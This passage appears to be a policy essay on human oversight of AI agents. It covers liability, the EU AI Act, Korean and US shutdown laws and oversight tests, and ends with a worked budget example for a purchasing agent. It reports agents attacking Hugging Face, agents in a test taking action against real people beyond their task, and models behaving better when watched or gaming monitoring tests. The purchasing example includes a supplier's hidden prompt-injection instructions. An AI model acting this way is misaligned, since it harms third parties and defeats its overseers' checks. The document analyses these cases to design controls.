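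The claim holds more clearly in court when the law has not already made an organisation responsible. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

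Vasquez had been looking at a phone and could have watched the road instead, so the driver did have some control. But the NTSB also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that develops when a car usually drives well. The driver had only the last chance to prevent the crash, using a system and under working conditions that Uber had chosen.

The claim only partly fits medicine. Many doctors have real control because they have more time and independent information than a safety driver. They are also judged in negligence law by whether their conduct was reasonable. The claim fits best where a hospital gives a doctor too little time to check the software, or where the maker's warning does not help the doctor identify wrong results. It fits badly in trading, where the law put the duty on the firm before anything went wrong.

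The AI Act partly follows the trading model, because it places oversight duties on providers and deployers and none directly on the employee who watches the system. But it does not stop an employer from disciplining that employee, or a prosecutor from charging them under national criminal law. The employee's best defence may be records of workload, training and past overrides, which the deployer controls.

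## Which conditions for effective control general AI meets

Human oversight is meant to prevent accidents, while courts can hold the responsible company liable after one. In aviation, medicine and trading, oversight works best under seven conditions, several of which have little to do with the person watching the machine.

Whether AI meets the conditions for effective control depends on the kind of product. A narrow AI product does one job, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. A general-purpose agent carries out whatever task its user describes, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a company payment card. The ratings below are rough and describe typical practice.

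| Condition | Aviation | Medicine | Trading | Narrow AI products | General-purpose agents | What could close the gap for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded task with known limits | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly law, by restricting what agents can reach |
| A trained overseer with authority | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Sometimes | Rarely | Law |
| Enough time to act | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Law, by requiring limits and delays |
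| Performance measured before and after release | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Law and better tests |
| Incidents reported and investigated | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Law |
| One operator able to stop the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not | Law and technology |
| A machine that does not respond strategically to being overseen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | Mostly technology |

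### Tasks, overseers and time

An autopilot has a fixed set of modes, a diagnostic program has a stated medical purpose, and a trading algorithm may only trade what its firm allows. A program that ranks CVs is similarly limited. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, but a deployer can limit what it can access. An agent that can order only from twelve approved suppliers can do much less harm than one with an unrestricted browser and a credit card, even if both run on the same model.

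The law could require such restrictions, just as RTS 6 requires a firm to limit a new algorithm's orders and venues. The restrictions remove some of the flexibility that made the agent worth buying, and they don't establish how well it performs within its limits.

The law can most easily fix overseers' lack of training and authority, since employers already know how to train people and define their powers in writing. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require both for high-risk systems from December 2027. But an agent that books travel or orders supplies will usually not be high-risk, and its overseer is often just the employee who wants the task done.

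Trading mostly fails the time condition but is still controlled, because automatic limits act before anyone can. Agents that work faster than people can read need similar limits. A law could also require a delay before actions that are hard to reverse, such as an hour's wait before the first payment to a new supplier. With narrow products, the decision can often wait a day, so the employer determines whether the reviewer has enough time for each case.

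### Measurement and incidents

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes three parts of overseeing advanced AI: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Aviation does all three under binding rules.

The provider of a narrow product can test it on past cases if the right answers are known. An agent's performance also depends on its instructions, tools and model version, so a company's agent may behave differently after the developer updates the model, even if the company has changed nothing. The law could require new tests after such updates and make providers publish the results, which most do not do now. But it cannot supply a good test for an open-ended task, where people may disagree about what counts as success.

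Perez notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers would not have to report an agent for wasting a company's money. People in aviation learn a great deal from minor events, so a threshold this high excludes many reports that would be useful.

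The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows how investigation works when no general duty requires it. The first account described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. OpenAI's later technical report and an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research established that many agents had been working together. A regulator who relied on the first account would have prepared for a single system straying instead of many agents cooperating.

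In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most testing. Publishing this was good practice, but AISI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. An air accident investigator is independent of the operator and can demand evidence. Legislators could create a similar body for AI without any technical breakthrough.

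### Stopping the system, and systems that respond to oversight

Narrow products are usually easy to switch off, but control over an agent is often divided among several companies. A law could require the deployer to keep all of an agent's passwords and payment rights in one place, so that one employee can revoke them together. Knowing everything the agent has already started is more of a technical problem.

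The last condition, that a system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, is taken for granted in all three older fields. An autopilot, for example, does not fly better because a pilot is watching. If an AI agent behaves better when it expects to be watched, tests will overstate its safety and its own records may mislead investigators, so failing this condition also weakens several others. AISI reported in 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

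No statute can make a model indifferent to oversight. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that greater capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. Legislators could therefore bar models that fail monitoring tests from access to payments, infrastructure or the training of other models. The tests would have to be hard for a strategic model to game. Limits enforced by other software are less vulnerable to gaming because, for example, a bank's system can refuse a payment whatever the agent intended.

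### Standards and guidance for Article 14

In the EU, the specific requirements that Article 14 places on high-risk systems depend largely on technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, in December 2025.

A non-binding guide by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether the overseer notices. For example, an insulin system might propose a dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to reject it and enter the right one. The provider would build this mode, and the deployer would use it to train and assess staff.

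AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could take effect. This is safer, but the tests will probably overstate the share of errors that overseers catch at work, because people miss a larger share when errors are rare, as the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues did. A deployer could plant errors in live work if software reliably removed them before they took effect, but in the insulin example even a small chance of the software failing would be too much.

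The guide usually recommends that a person approve every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It discourages reviewing actions only afterwards, since the harm may be hard to reverse. That is a sound reason, but people tend to stop reading approval requests when there are many. The guide's example has a doctor validate each insulin dose, but automated pumps already in use adjust the dose every few minutes. It would be more realistic to preset limits on the dose and have a doctor review the overall pattern.

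Two other recommendations are easier to adopt. The system should record what it proposed and what the person finally did, so that an inspector can see how often the two differ. Employees should also be able to switch it off immediately, and there should be a plan for keeping the service going, because they may hesitate to switch it off if nobody knows how to do its work without it.

### Checklists and experiments

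An inspector still has to decide whether the oversight works. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways to test this. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that there is a stop button and that the overseer is trained and knows about automation bias. In an experiment, overseers supervise the system for a set time while researchers count how many errors they notice and how often they override it correctly.

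Checklists are cheap, but a company can pass one even if its oversight does not work. Experiments produce real evidence, but they need specialists, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat them after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by requiring an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. I expect that rule to miss the worst cases, because a company with weak oversight and tidy paperwork would get a clear result and avoid the experiment.

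They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it did the best it could. Small firms, meanwhile, may avoid useful AI because they cannot tell whether they would comply.

A standard would also have to settle what the overseer is there to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals, and each needs a different test:

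- For a hand-over, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. The test is whether they understand the situation in time.
- For error detection, the person finds wrong outputs and overrides them. Planted errors can measure this.
- For synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A test has to compare all three results.

Synergy is too demanding as a general legal minimum, since the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did not find it on average. A provider could instead state which goal its safety case relies on and supply evidence for it, as American law requires aircraft manufacturers to do for their assumptions about how pilots will react.

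### Shutdown powers in Korea and the EU

South Korea's emergency shutdown power comes from the older of its two laws on the subject, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. A company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that developers build the shutdown function, so a company could receive a request it has no technical means of meeting. Perez also doubts that the power could work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to using it.

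The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, requires providers of high-impact AI to assign people to manage and oversee it. The Act also includes duties to manage risks and respond to safety accidents. After an investigation, the minister can order a company to end or correct a violation, but the order applies to the violation, not the running system. The Act mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it, which suggests that legislators did not consider the problem solved.

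The European Commission has a separate power to make providers restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine those that refuse. The EU's voluntary code of practice also lists losing the ability to shut down a model as a systemic risk. Companies that sign the code promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether they are.

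### Bills in the US Congress

Several bills before Congress would address the missing conditions, but none had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, deals most directly with the ability to stop a system. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a defined kind of incident. The bill went to a House subcommittee.

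The power to suspend one pattern of use would often be the most useful of these, because it could avoid a complete withdrawal like Anthropic's in June. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have asked developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Three broader bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The regulator could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight," which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against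 third parties, so a company like Hugging Face would have a clearer claim if somebody else's agents attacked it.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the Act became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The government could therefore order a stop well before it had most of the means to gather evidence. The sponsors announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In early December the text was still a discussion draft and had one Republican backer.

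Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, much as regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. It relies on independent organisations for testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on them, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version of the FRONTIER Act as combining independent audits and incident reporting with uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and its former Republican lead, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it.

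Even bills with committee support have moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The three broader bills concentrate on advanced models and their developers, so someone still has to decide what an ordinary company's AI agent may do with the company's money.

### A purchasing agent with a monthly budget

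A company gives an AI agent €60,000 a month to buy office and laboratory supplies. The agent normally places 1,000 sound orders worth €40,000. In one bad month, three other things happen:

- The agent misreads a quantity and orders €30,000 of gloves that nobody needs.
- A software fault makes it repeat a €200 order 100 times within an hour, which adds €20,000.
- A dishonest supplier hides instructions to AI agents on its web page. Over four weeks, the agent places 300 useless orders of €30 each, worth €9,000.

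At first the budget is only an instruction to the agent, and an employee approves every order. If this reviewer notices the glove order nine times out of ten, the average loss from it is €3,000. The reviewer spots the repeated order after approving ten copies, which cost €2,000. The €30 orders look like all the others, so the reviewer rejects only one in ten of them, and the rest cost €8,100. At 20 seconds an order, reviewing takes more than seven hours a month.

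The company then replaces the reviewer with limits in its payment system that the agent cannot change. No order may exceed €2,000, and total spending may not exceed €4,000 a day or €60,000 a month. After five identical orders in a day, the agent switches itself off until an employee restarts it, as trading algorithms must after a set number of repetitions.

The limits block the glove order and cap the loss from the repeated order at €1,000. If the agent split the glove order into smaller ones, the daily limit would soon stop it. But all 300 small orders pass, because they add only €450 to an ordinary day's total of €2,000. A daily limit low enough to block them would also block sound orders whenever the company was slightly busier than usual.

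Next, the company adds tracing by requiring every order to carry the number of an employee's request, taken from a system the agent cannot edit. Tracing does not stop anything by itself, but it gives an independent monitor something to check. The monitor, who works in finance and does not report to the purchasing manager, spends an hour a week looking for unusual suppliers and orders without a request. After the first week, the monitor finds 75 orders placed with one new supplier that no employee requested.

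If the monitor can only alert the purchasing manager, who takes another week to act, the small orders cost €4,500. If the monitor can stop the agent and cancel its open orders, the purchases end at €2,250. If 25 of the 75 orders have not yet shipped, cancelling them saves another €750. An employee can use the same stop to cancel the five repeated orders before they ship.

| Arrangement | Loss on gloves | Loss on repeated order | Loss on small orders | Total loss |
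|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | €3,000 on average | €2,000 | €8,100 | €13,100 |
| Limits alone | €0 | €1,000 | €9,000 | €10,000 |
| Limits, tracing and independent monitoring | €0 | €1,000 | €4,500 | €5,500 |
| The same with a stop | €0 | €0 | €1,500 | €1,500 |

The figures are invented, and a reviewer who caught half of the small orders would do slightly better than the limits alone. The difference between the kinds of error depends less on the exact figures. Limits are good at stopping large or rapid errors, but small errors only show up when somebody looks at many orders together. The final arrangement also takes about four hours of routine checking a month instead of more than seven.

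The monitor still misses some bad purchases. The supplier could take only ten orders a month and trick employees into requesting them, so that every order has a genuine request number. If the monitor also checks 50 of the month's 1,010 orders in detail, the chance of picking at least one of the ten is about 40 per cent. The company loses €300 a month, so checking more orders would hardly be worth it. But if 10,000 companies use the same agent, the supplier collects €3 million a month, and nobody is likely to notice the pattern unless the companies report such cases to someone who can compare them.
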